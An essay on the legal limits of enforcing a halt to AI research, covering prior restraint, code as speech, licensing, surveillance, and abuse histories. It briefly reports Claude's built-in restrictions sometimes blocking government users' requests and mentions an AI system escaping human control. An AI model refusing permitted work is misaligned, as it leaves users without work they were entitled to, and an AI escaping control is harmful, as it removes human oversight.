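In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), a federal judge in the Western District of Wisconsin found that the government had met Stewart's test. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article on how a hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine. His editor wanted to show that official secrecy did not protect anyone. In February 1979 the magazine sent a copy to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. Officials replied that much of it was Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused. The government sued on 8 March, and Judge Robert Warren temporarily banned publication the next day.

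The magazine argued that any diligent person could find the same facts in public sources. The government replied that public facts could become secret once someone put them together. Its witnesses included Hans Bethe, who swore that Morland's manuscript contained design ideas missing from the public literature. Officials had made cuts to Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb in 1950, and an expert for the magazine relied on that article.

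Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get a bomb sooner, and he counted that as direct and immediate harm. He also reasoned that if he wrongly silenced the magazine, the error could be corrected later, whereas wrongly allowing publication might result in nuclear war. On 26 March, because of this "disparity of risk", he issued a preliminary injunction that he believed was the first of its kind in American history.

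The ban lasted about six months. While the magazine was appealing, Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, set out similar information in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The *Press Connection*, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter in September, and the government dropped its case. The Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October in a one-word order, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). The magazine published Morland's article in November.

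No higher court ever reviewed Warren's reasoning. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, considers it a continuing precedent for cases about classified information, but other judges do not have to follow it. The injunction also failed in practice because it bound the magazine and its staff but left Hansen and the *Press Connection* free to publish until the government got an order against them too.

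### Permits to speak

Some prior restraints work through permits. Maryland once required cinemas to get a censorship board's approval before showing any film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck the system down because a cinema owner could wait a long time for a decision and then had to go to court to reverse it. The ruling set three conditions for such systems: the censor must decide within a short, fixed period, a court must be able to review the decision quickly, and the censor must go to court and prove the ban is justified. Justices have since disagreed about whether the third condition applies to every permit system.

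A compulsory review of AI papers would have trouble meeting these conditions. If officials objected to 200 papers a year, they might have to bring 200 court cases, and a judge would have to understand the disputed method in each one. Reviewing the two bird flu papers took months.

Even with fast procedures, the government would need a sufficient reason to suppress a scientific paper. Maryland's board was supposed to stop only films that the state could lawfully ban, such as obscene ones, and *Freedman* was about how quickly and fairly it made that decision. An accurate scientific paper, by contrast, is ordinarily lawful.

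Prepublication review is easier to defend when the author has agreed to it, as the *Snepp* ruling on CIA staff shows. Grant conditions that require it are less secure. In *Stanford University v. Sullivan* (1991), a federal judge struck down a clause in a government contract for artificial heart research that let officials object before the university published preliminary results. The ruling came from only one trial court, but a similar clause in an AI grant would invite the same challenge.

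### Whether code is speech

The student in the test case closely resembles Daniel Bernstein, who invented an encryption method called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley in the 1990s. He described it in a paper and in less than four pages of source code, the version of a program that people write and read. When he asked whether he could publish, the State Department told him that both were munitions and needed an export licence. The department dropped that claim about the paper after he sued.

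In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one for Bernstein, holding that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The export rules failed the *Freedman* conditions. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought it inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but could avoid the deadline by referring an application to the president, and no court could review the final decision. Bernstein did not have to apply for a licence before suing, whereas in the Netherlands Fouchier lost his chance to contest the licence requirement because he had applied for a licence and received it.

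The majority added that if the government was trying to stop the flow of scientific ideas, rather than of encryption products, its efforts would "strike deep into the heartland of the First Amendment". A ban on publishing training methods would have that aim. The dissenting judge thought most people wanted encryption code for what it did, not for any idea it expressed, and would have treated exporting it more like conduct than speech.

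Bernstein's victory has little formal authority because the Ninth Circuit later withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The government then relaxed the export rules, and the larger panel never ruled.

The following year, in the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online won a similar ruling that the First Amendment protects source code. But the judges said that how far the government may regulate code depends partly on what the code does. They would have applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a restriction serves an important interest and that the harms are real and "not merely conjectural". They sent the case back to the trial court because the export rules had just changed.

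The government did better in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), a Second Circuit case. Film studios had sued the publisher of a hacker magazine for posting a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. The judges agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order to take the program down. They considered the order content-neutral because it targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

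A government could cite *Corley* to argue that it may stop the student from posting working code that makes training cheaper. Its argument against the student's paper would be weaker, because a computer can't run the paper and the only danger comes from what readers learn from it. But a capable AI system can now turn a clear description into code, so a rule that covered only code would not keep the method from spreading.

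### Classification and model approval

Mark and Scher compare two policies, classifying AI research and requiring the government to approve AI models before release. They expect courts to treat classification as a "classic" prior restraint, which would have to meet Stewart's test. They think model approval would more likely count as an "administrative" restraint, which could survive if it had clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and if the government bore the burden of proof. If judges considered the safety tests content-neutral, they might not require even those procedures.

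They also think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not a model's weights. They liken weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and write that the Ninth Circuit refused to protect it. But the judges gave no opinion on object code because Snuffle's author had not used any. The paper also wrongly describes Snuffle as a tool for finding security flaws. These errors leave the main distinction intact, but the case supports the argument about weights less than it appears to. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) presents the paper as a starting point in a field outside the expertise of the MIRI team that supervised it.

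Approving models seems easier to defend than classifying research, mainly because a model is a product that does things. The same reasoning favours limits on training runs and chips. *AI's Challenges to Free Speech Doctrine* (Bangert, 2025) draws a similar lesson from the Supreme Court's unanimous ruling that year on TikTok. The law forced the app's Chinese owner to sell it or leave the American market. The Court upheld it partly because the government wanted to keep users' data from China, a goal unrelated to what people said on the app. An official who blocks a paper on training methods has no comparable reason unrelated to what the paper says.

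Both policies would need a new law. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), agencies have needed clear permission from Congress to decide questions of great economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court also told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of their own powers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, but Mark and Scher think that law is meant to secure supplies for national defence, not to restrict research. A statute would also help against a free-speech challenge. Warren thought the Atomic Energy Act was the most important difference between his case and the Pentagon Papers.

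Even with a new law, ordinary rulemaking might be too slow. Mark and Scher describe a White House review of up to 90 days, a public comment period of 30 to 60 days, and a second review of up to 90 days. Together these could take 240 days, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer comments. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the computation needed for a given capability would halve in that time. Congress could exempt the agency from these steps, as Mark and Scher recommend, but researchers would then have less chance to point out a badly drafted definition before it took effect.

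### Whether a feared catastrophe is enough

Supporters of a halt could make Warren's argument about disparity of risk. Wrongly suppressing a training method would slow AI development, but nobody could correct the mistake if a judge wrongly allowed the method and superintelligence killed everyone. Warren also accepted that merely helping a country move faster could be direct harm, and he was not deterred by complete disagreement among wise and patriotic experts.

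But when Warren ruled, hydrogen bombs had existed for more than 26 years and nobody doubted what they could do. Mark and Scher acknowledge that nobody has demonstrated comparable destruction by AI, and that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint because of a speculative risk, even an existential one. Warren's reasoning could also be extended well beyond weapons. Brennan's rule against conjecture guards against this, because if the size of a possible disaster could make up for weak evidence that it will happen, officials could suppress almost any research by describing a terrible enough outcome.

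The student's paper would be a particularly hard case for the government. The method would cause harm only if it were combined with other advances, somebody built a dangerous system with them, and that system escaped human control. A court could hardly call the damage from publishing the paper direct and immediate. The government would have a stronger case against a paper describing a method that let an ordinary computer run a system already known to be dangerous.

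Mark and Scher find some support for the government in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The plaintiffs wanted to teach two designated terrorist groups how to resolve conflicts peacefully. The Supreme Court upheld a law that made this a crime, reasoning that such help could free up a group's resources for violence. The Court did not require proof that either group was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher use the case to defend model approval, arguing that a released model could likewise help dangerous people.

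*Holder* gives less support to a ban on publishing papers. The Court stressed that the law covered only help given to, or coordinated with, a listed foreign group, and left people free to speak independently. A student who publishes for everyone is speaking independently. The case also concerned a criminal penalty, not an order forbidding publication, so it did not weaken the presumption against prior restraint.

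A government could avoid that presumption by punishing researchers after they publish. Stewart accepted that Congress may pass criminal laws to protect government secrets. But a method that a student invents privately is not obviously the government's secret, and a law that punishes speech for its content must usually pass strict scrutiny, which means it must serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. The law must also be clear enough for people to know what it forbids. The draft agreement would probably have to define "significantly" and "dramatically" with numbers before a court would let anyone go to prison under those terms.

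If an AI system finds and writes up a method without human help, it is unclear whose speech the government would be restricting. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether the First Amendment still protects a company's choices when an AI tool makes them. But the Supreme Court has long protected people's right to receive information, so a scientist who wanted to read the method might have a claim even if no person wrote it.

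### Licences for people

A licence to run experiments is easier to defend than a licence to publish. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the First Amendment protects experiments themselves, and governments already license work with pathogens and radioactive materials. The majority in *Bernstein* contrasted export licences for source code with building permits, which are not aimed at speech even though an official might misuse them against a newspaper. A permit to train models above a certain size looks more like a building permit. That comparison is weaker for small experiments that produce only knowledge, especially if officials refuse permits because of what the researcher might discover.

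American courts also distinguish between serving clients and addressing the public. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the SEC tried to stop a financial adviser from publishing investment newsletters after he had lost his registration. The Supreme Court ruled that the registration law did not cover genuine newsletters. Three justices would have gone further and held that the state may license people who advise particular clients but may not require a licence to speak to the public. A researcher who posts a paper resembles the newsletter publisher, while an AI engineer who builds a model for an employer resembles the adviser with clients.

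Some lower courts once gave less protection to anything people said as part of a licensed profession. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court declined to recognise professional speech as a separate category, but still allowed states to regulate professional conduct that happens to involve speech. A state could therefore discipline an engineer more easily for running an illegal experiment than for explaining one in a lecture.

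The government would normally have to give refused applicants its reasons and a fair chance to answer them, although courts often defer to officials on security clearances. A licence that excluded people for their opinions would be very hard to defend in court.

### Searches and surveillance

The Fourth Amendment generally requires officials to get a warrant, based on probable cause, before they read private messages. In 1972 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the Nixon administration's claim that national security allowed it to wiretap domestic groups without a warrant. Routinely intercepting the messages of 70,000 researchers, nearly all of them innocent, would be very hard to reconcile with that ruling. Foreigners abroad have much weaker protection, and American intelligence agencies already collect their messages without individual warrants.

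The Fourth Amendment gives less protection to records held by companies. In the 1970s the Supreme Court decided that people lose most of that protection for information they give to a bank or telephone company. It limited this rule in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which required a warrant for long-term records of where a person's phone had been. A federal appeals court had already required one for the contents of emails. The same reasoning may protect private conversations with a chatbot, but probably not a cloud company's billing records for the use of eight chips.

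Workplace monitoring would be easier to defend. A private company can usually monitor its own equipment, but if the government orders the monitoring, it may count as a government search. In 1989 the Court treated federally regulated drug tests of railway staff as searches but upheld them without warrants, because a mistake by a train crew could kill people. Inspectors at a frontier AI company could make a similar argument, especially if they looked only at code and experiment logs. That argument would not justify searching an unlicensed student's home without a warrant.

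Secrecy can keep even a strong claim out of court. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), journalists and lawyers who feared the government was reading their messages with people abroad lost 5–4 because they could not show that interception was "certainly impending". People monitored in secret usually have no such proof unless prosecutors use the messages against them.

### European law

European judges apply a more flexible test. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, protects the freedom to receive and share information. A government may restrict this freedom by law for purposes such as national security if the restriction is "necessary in a democratic society". The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg asks whether the rule is clear, its aim is legitimate, and its burden is proportionate to its benefit. The court often gives governments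 considerable discretion on security.

The Convention does not forbid prior restraints, but the Strasbourg court examines them closely. In 1986 the British government got court orders that stopped two newspapers from printing allegations from *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a former intelligence officer. The Strasbourg court ruled that the orders were lawful at first but became unlawful after July 1987, when the book came out in the United States and its contents were no longer secret. An order against the student's paper might likewise be lawful until someone posted the method abroad.

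Science gets extra protection in Europe. Swiss judges had forbidden a researcher to repeat his claim that microwaved food was dangerous. In *Hertel v. Switzerland* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour, even though most scientists disagreed with him. Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires scientific research to be "free of constraint" and protects academic freedom. The Charter still allows proportionate limits that leave the essence of the right intact, and it binds national governments only when they apply EU law. The EU's Court of Justice relied on Article 13 in 2020, when it ruled against a Hungarian law that had driven the Central European University's American degree programmes out of Budapest.

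These rules might leave a European government more room than an American one to block a few clearly dangerous papers. When a lower Dutch court upheld the requirement that Fouchier get an export licence, it showed how readily a judge may accept a security argument. But a government would have to explain why milder measures, such as limits on chips or a short delay, would not be enough. A ban lasting decades would need stronger reasons than one lasting months, and officials would presumably have to show periodically that it was still necessary.

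A licensing system could also fail for being too broad. In *Sidabras and Džiautas v. Lithuania* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for two former KGB officers whom the state had barred from many private-sector jobs for ten years. The judges accepted that Lithuania could protect its security, but found that the ban covered too many ordinary jobs. A rule that kept people with knowledge of forbidden AI methods out of all computing jobs would raise the same objection.

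The European Court of Human Rights has been more willing than American courts to hear complaints about secret surveillance. In *Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), it let a Russian editor challenge a phone-tapping system without proving that anyone had tapped his phone. But in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), it ruled that bulk interception, which collects messages from many people, can be lawful. An independent body must authorise the interception at the start, officials must justify their search terms, and another independent body must be able to review the whole operation. The British system failed because it lacked some of these safeguards. Governments mostly use bulk interception to look for unknown foreign threats, so a government that used it to monitor its own scientists would have more to justify.

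The court was stricter about encryption in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024). Russia had ordered the messaging service Telegram to help decrypt some users' messages, which the judges found disproportionate because weakening the encryption would have exposed every user. A 2017 ruling against Romania also requires employers to keep monitoring proportionate and to tell staff about it in advance. Secret monitoring software on the student's phone might be lawful with an independent warrant and good evidence, but weakening a messaging service for everyone probably would not be.

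### China

China's constitution guarantees freedom of speech, private correspondence and scientific research, but Chinese courts cannot strike down a law for violating it. That power belongs to a committee of the national legislature, which the Communist Party controls. A researcher can sue an agency over an ordinary decision, such as the refusal of a licence, but courts do not hear challenges to acts of state in defence or foreign affairs. Judges are also not independent of the Party.

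The practical limits on the Chinese government are political and economic. It wants its AI companies to compete, needs skilled people to stay, and may listen to senior scientists who warn that a rule will damage research. Those considerations could lead it to soften a halt, but a student in Beijing could not enforce them in court.

### The most and least exposed instruments

In the United States, a duty on everyone to submit AI papers for review would probably be the easiest of the four instruments to defeat. It would delay thousands of harmless papers, and any researcher could challenge it without first applying for permission. Classification of privately discovered methods would be nearly as vulnerable, though the government could cite Warren's ruling and the long survival of the Atomic Energy Act. Mass interception of Americans' messages would also be likely to lose if someone could prove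 they were a target and get into court. Licences for experiments at large AI companies and review that employees had accepted in their contracts would be the safest.

In Europe, courts would be most likely to strike down indiscriminate monitoring, especially if it weakened encryption or lacked independent approval. A narrow licensing system that gave reasons for its decisions and allowed appeals would have the best chance of surviving. Prepublication review and classification would fall in between, because judges could uphold them for a small set of dangerous results and reject them for a whole field. In China, someone refused a licence would have the best chance of at least getting a hearing, provided officials had not called the matter one of national security. Secret classification and monitoring would face almost no challenge in court.

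## How could these powers be used for political control?

It is easier for a court to strike down a bad law than to catch officials using a valid law for a bad purpose. A government that wanted to silence a scientist or punish a company could refuse a licence, classify a result or hold up a paper, and give a lawful reason each time. Five features make a power easier to abuse in this way:

- a vague category, which lets officials decide case by case whom it covers
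- secret reasons, which the person affected cannot answer
- a single decision-maker, or several who answer to the same superior
- an appeal that is slow or missing
- control over people's livelihoods, so that a refusal hurts even if nobody goes to prison

The draft agreement already has some of these features. It gives no figure for what counts as a "dramatic" improvement in efficiency, and its director-general could change which research is forbidden overnight, though only for thirty days.

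### Robert Oppenheimer's clearance

After directing the Los Alamos laboratory during the Second World War, Robert Oppenheimer chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons. In 1949 the committee advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, which made him powerful enemies. Four years later William Borden, a former congressional aide, told the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut him off from secrets, and the commission suspended his clearance in December 1953.

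Most of the charges were about Oppenheimer's Communist friends and relatives, and the government had known about nearly all of them when it cleared him in the 1940s. One charge was about his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman and an old opponent of Oppenheimer's, chose the panel that heard the case. The FBI listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and reported them to Strauss. The lawyers could not see many of the secret documents the government used to question witnesses.

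The panel found Oppenheimer loyal but voted 2–1 against restoring his clearance. The commission agreed 4–1 on 29 June 1954, a day before his advisory contract would have run out. It could have kept secrets from him by not renewing the contract, so protecting secrets was probably not its only aim. Still, Oppenheimer had lied to security officers in 1943 about an attempt to get information for the Soviet Union, and a fair panel might also have refused him clearance.

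In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the decision because the commission had broken its own rules. She did not decide whether he should have had a clearance. After the decision he had at least kept his post at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which did not require one.

### Scientists who could not travel

In early 1952 the State Department refused a passport to Linus Pauling, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology and an outspoken peace campaigner. He wanted to attend a London meeting on protein structure, his own subject. Officials wrote only that the trip "would not be in the best interests of the United States". They later said they suspected him of being a Communist, which he had denied under oath. Ruth Shipley, who ran the passport office, had almost complete discretion over such cases.

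After protests in the press, the State Department let Pauling visit Britain and France that summer, but it refused him again for later trips. He got a passport to travel to Stockholm in 1954, after he won the Nobel Prize. In a 1958 case brought by the artist Rockwell Kent, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Congress had never authorised the department to refuse passports because of people's beliefs.

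The first refusal probably did not keep Pauling from discovering the structure of DNA, although some accounts claim he would have done so after seeing Rosalind Franklin's X-ray photographs in London. His colleague Robert Corey went to the meeting and saw some of them, and Pauling was in England a few months later but did not visit Franklin's laboratory. The harm we can be sure of is smaller. Pauling missed a conference and spent more than two years not knowing whether he could leave the country.

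From the late 1960s, many Soviet Jews applied to emigrate, and the Soviet authorities refused a number of scientists on the grounds that they knew too many state secrets. Alexander Lerner, a specialist in control systems, applied in 1971, lost his post, and could not leave until 1988. Officials did not have to identify the secret or say when it would expire. Applicants often lost their jobs, and the state could then prosecute them for not working. Some held scientific seminars in Moscow flats to keep up with their fields. The police arrested several organisers before an international session in 1974, but the seminars continued.

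Some of the refusals may have been honest, since a country with a large weapons programme has secrets to protect, but nobody outside the security services could tell which ones. The practice continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. In *Bartik v. Russia* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated a former rocket engineer's rights by refusing him a passport because of his past secret work.

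China already stops commercial AI researchers from travelling abroad, and a halt would give every member government a similar reason to restrict its own AI researchers. Because that reason would often be genuine, governments could easily use it as a pretext when they had other motives for refusing someone permission to travel.

### John Bolton's book

John Bolton submitted his memoir, which was critical of President Trump, for review in December 2019. Ellen Knight, a career official at the National Security Council, led the review and spent about four months working through the manuscript with him. In April 2020 she concluded that the revised version contained no classified information.

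Bolton never received the written approval. In May Michael Ellis, a political appointee who had recently taken over the council's intelligence section, reviewed the book again and decided that it still contained secrets. Bolton's publisher went ahead anyway, and the government sued in June. Judge Royce Lamberth refused to stop publication because copies were already all over the country, but he thought Bolton had probably broken his secrecy agreement and put national security at risk.

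Knight gave her account that September in a letter from her lawyer. She said that Ellis had no training in this kind of review when he conducted his, and that he wrongly marked passages as secret. She also said that White House staff told her to delay answering Bolton's request for a quick decision on his Ukraine chapter. Trump was then facing an impeachment trial over Ukraine. Later, government lawyers pressed her to sign a statement supporting the lawsuit, and she refused. In her view, political appointees had taken over a process meant to be apolitical.

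The government maintained that the decision was never Knight's alone. Several senior officials, including the head of the NSA, swore that the book contained classified information, some of it highly sensitive. The Justice Department dropped the case in June 2021, under a new president, so no court decided whose account was right.

Honest reviewers can disagree about a long book, and the NSA's head had no obvious stake in Trump's reputation. But people who worked for Trump had the final say over Bolton's book, which attacked him, and Bolton could not defend himself in public by printing the disputed passages. A scientist whose paper embarrassed the officials in charge of a halt to AI research would have the same problem.

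### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms ruled out using them for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Its head, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree. If it did not, he would label it a "supply chain risk", which shuts a company out of military contracts, or use emergency powers to make it supply the models.

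Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which reached different conclusions.

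Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter a model during a military operation, that it wanted a role in approving operational decisions, and that it had questioned Claude's use in a real operation. He also complained that the company had acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

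Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026 in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. She treated the complaint about the press as direct evidence that the government was punishing criticism. Nobody disputed that Anthropic could not access or change a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are opaque. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract to say "we are very close here", which seems inconsistent with regarding Anthropic as a saboteur.

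The government won the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), on 25 September. The D.C. Circuit held, by two votes to one, that the Pentagon had good grounds to see a risk. Claude's built-in restrictions had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked, and the dispute over the overseas operation left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed.

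The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but found that the refusal to sign had caused the designation. Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the majority's argument that Anthropic had called for limits on AI for years, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025 and acted against it only when talks broke down. Thayer argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a vendor that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for the forces that depend on it. Thayer filed a brief for the government, but the worry is reasonable, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose another supplier.

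The timeline explains why the Pentagon would end the contract better than it explains why Hegseth announced a ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that the Justice Department retreated from the ban in court, saying contractors could still use Claude for other customers. But more than a hundred corporate customers had already asked Anthropic how they might be affected, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue that year.

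The difference between the two laws shows how much a vague category can cover. The law before Lin covers sabotage by an "adversary". The law before the D.C. Circuit covers "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a product to affect how it operates, which could describe almost any company that restricts its own software. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, concluding that the law did not authorise the Pentagon's action, so she did not address the free speech question.

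Neither court's ruling has settled the dispute. After Lin's ruling, Michael said that the designation still stood, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Samuel Morse expected the judges to agree to a rehearing, but they had apparently not decided by 20 November.

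The time courts take to rule also matters. Lin suspended the government's measures within a month. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the D.C. Circuit refused to do so in April, citing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". The court then took until nearly seven months after the designation to rule. Anthropic could sell to other customers in the meantime, but a company that needed a licence to do any research might not survive such a wait.

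### Approval without a law

The White House has also influenced which AI models companies release, mostly without formal powers. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic wanted to give more companies access to Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability that it had shared with selected organisations so they could fix their software. The White House said no and Anthropic complied, according to thezvi's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*. It was not clear that the White House had any legal authority to refuse.

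Neil Chilson, a technology policy specialist quoted there, thought this refusal did little harm but set a bad precedent. He argues that informal decisions can be worse than formal regulation because they favour well-connected companies. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government contracts, adds that officials may not need a law if companies must cooperate with testing to sell to the government. thezvi supports a formal approval system for the most powerful models but fears that an improvised one would become "a weapon of insiders against outsiders".

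Later that year, export controls led Anthropic to suspend its Mythos and Fable models. The controls did not cover other developers, who only had to consider a voluntary scheme in which the government tests a model's hacking ability 30 days before release. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that competing models had similar abilities and that the administration may have been punishing Anthropic again.

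EFF backed Anthropic in court, so it is not a neutral observer. Anthropic itself had also first described Mythos as too dangerous for general release, which offers an innocent explanation. But without a published standard that applies to everyone, outsiders cannot tell caution from revenge. The NSA's examination of unreleased models suggests that the vetting has grown since then.

### Visas for technology researchers

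In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would refuse visas to foreigners "responsible for, or complicit in" the censorship of Americans, and to their close relatives. The announcement referred to foreign officials, and the examples in an internal memo were mostly things only governments do, such as threatening arrests or fining American platforms. The first people affected were Brazilian judges.

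The category then grew. In December an internal cable told visa officers to check whether applicants for skilled-worker visas had worked in fact-checking, content moderation, compliance or online safety, and to try to find such people ineligible. The same month Rubio barred five people from the country. One was a former European commissioner, and the others ran private organisations that study or oppose online abuse and disinformation. One of them, Imran Ahmed, was already living legally in the United States and had no warning before Rubio declared him deportable.

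The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which has about 500 members in 47 countries, sued over the policy in March 2026. Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia suspended it on 14 July in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026). He accepted that the government may act against foreign officials who use their powers to censor Americans. But he found that the policy probably violated the First Amendment because it threatened researchers who wanted more content moderation but not anyone who wanted less.

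The government's lawyer told Judge Boasberg that the policy applied only to people who helped foreign governments censor. When Boasberg asked how that was consistent with including private researchers on Rubio's list, the lawyer said it would be unfair to judge the policy by those five examples. An immigration law protects foreigners from exclusion over lawful beliefs, but the secretary of state can override that protection by personally deciding that a compelling foreign policy interest requires the exclusion.

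The suspension is temporary. The Knight Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*, a page from the coalition's lawyers, reports that the two sides were still arguing over what the order covers.

Some members of the coalition had already narrowed their research or stopped speaking in public. Matias (2026), in *Protecting Science from Government Intimidation*, describes a young computer scientist who gave up international talks and changed research topic for fear of deportation. Matias also cites a January 2026 survey in which 36% of American researchers had abandoned plans for at least one project because they feared the consequences. The survey asked about government science policy in general, so we can't attribute the figure to visas. Matias gave evidence for the coalition, but the individual accounts are still believable, and they show how little enforcement it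 takes to deter researchers. Rubio named five people, and researchers who had never heard from the State Department changed their plans.

### The argument that a ban leads to tyranny

Some critics think a halt would do more than produce scattered abuses. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that the kind of global government needed to enforce a worldwide ban would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. The investor Peter Thiel has made a similar argument about fear of disasters in general. He thinks a totalitarian world state would probably come to power by promising safety from threats such as AI. Thiel has large investments in technology companies, but that does not make the argument wrong. It has four premises:

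1. Enforcing a ban on research requires wide powers over people.
2. Governments use such powers for other purposes.
3. Over a halt lasting decades, serious misuse becomes likely.
4. The resulting harm would be greater than the danger the halt avoids.

Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster (not MIRI's Peter Barnett), makes the best case for the first premise in *The Possibility of an Indefinite AI Pause* (2023). He argues that as computers and methods improve, smaller groups can do dangerous work, so the authorities have to watch more people every decade to keep the halt in place. MIRI's own calculations also suggest this. The research restrictions are meant to prevent it by slowing the improvement, so the premise is strongest if the restrictions work badly. A government would then have to choose between abandoning the halt and monitoring far more people than it had promised to.

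The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that American governments gained powers in wars and depressions and gave back only some of them afterwards. More recently, the NSA used the business-records section of a 2001 anti-terrorism law to collect the phone records of most Americans. Congress ended that programme in 2015 after Snowden revealed it, so such powers can also shrink. Other controls have stayed close to their purpose. International inspectors have visited chemical plants since 1997 without much sign of political misuse, and American officials vetting people who handle pathogens have refused few of them, mostly on ordinary legal grounds. But those systems check factories and laboratories more than opinions, and they don't involve reading anyone's messages.

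The third premise rests partly on arithmetic. Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance that a government that will seriously misuse the system comes to power. The chance is then about 10% over five years and 45% over thirty (1 − 0.98^30). The 2% is invented, and the real figure would vary widely between countries. But serious misuse need not lead to permanent tyranny. The United States refused passports to Pauling and others for years, yet it remained a democracy, and its courts eventually stopped the practice. The historical record is much stronger evidence that some officials would abuse these powers than it is for Belrose's conclusion.

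Whether someone accepts the fourth premise depends mostly on how dangerous they think AI is. If unrestricted development carries a 10% risk of human extinction and a halt would cut that in half, the halt would do more harm than good only if it added more than five percentage points of risk of something equally bad. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% would reject the same halt if it added more than half a point. Belrose thinks that work on making AI safe is going fairly well, so a much smaller risk of tyranny would be enough for her to oppose a halt than for someone at MIRI.

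### The reply from supporters of a halt

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk" but think the present course is riskier. They expect it to restrict only thousands or tens of thousands of people. They believe that narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries could prevent misuse, and they point out that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear research. Their main argument is that if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, and it might never be possible to remove them from power.

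Restricting only a small number of people is an advantage for everyone else. But political control often works through a few prominent people, and the restricted researchers would be among those best able to tell the public whether the halt was still necessary. The nuclear precedent is also less reassuring than Scher and colleagues suggest, because Strauss used the nuclear system against Oppenheimer.

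Putting several countries in control of enforcement would give dissidents only limited protection. American and Chinese inspectors would have strong reasons to look for hidden computers in each other's countries, but very little reason to protect dissidents there. A Chinese official who wanted to monitor a troublesome scientist could even cite an international obligation to do so.

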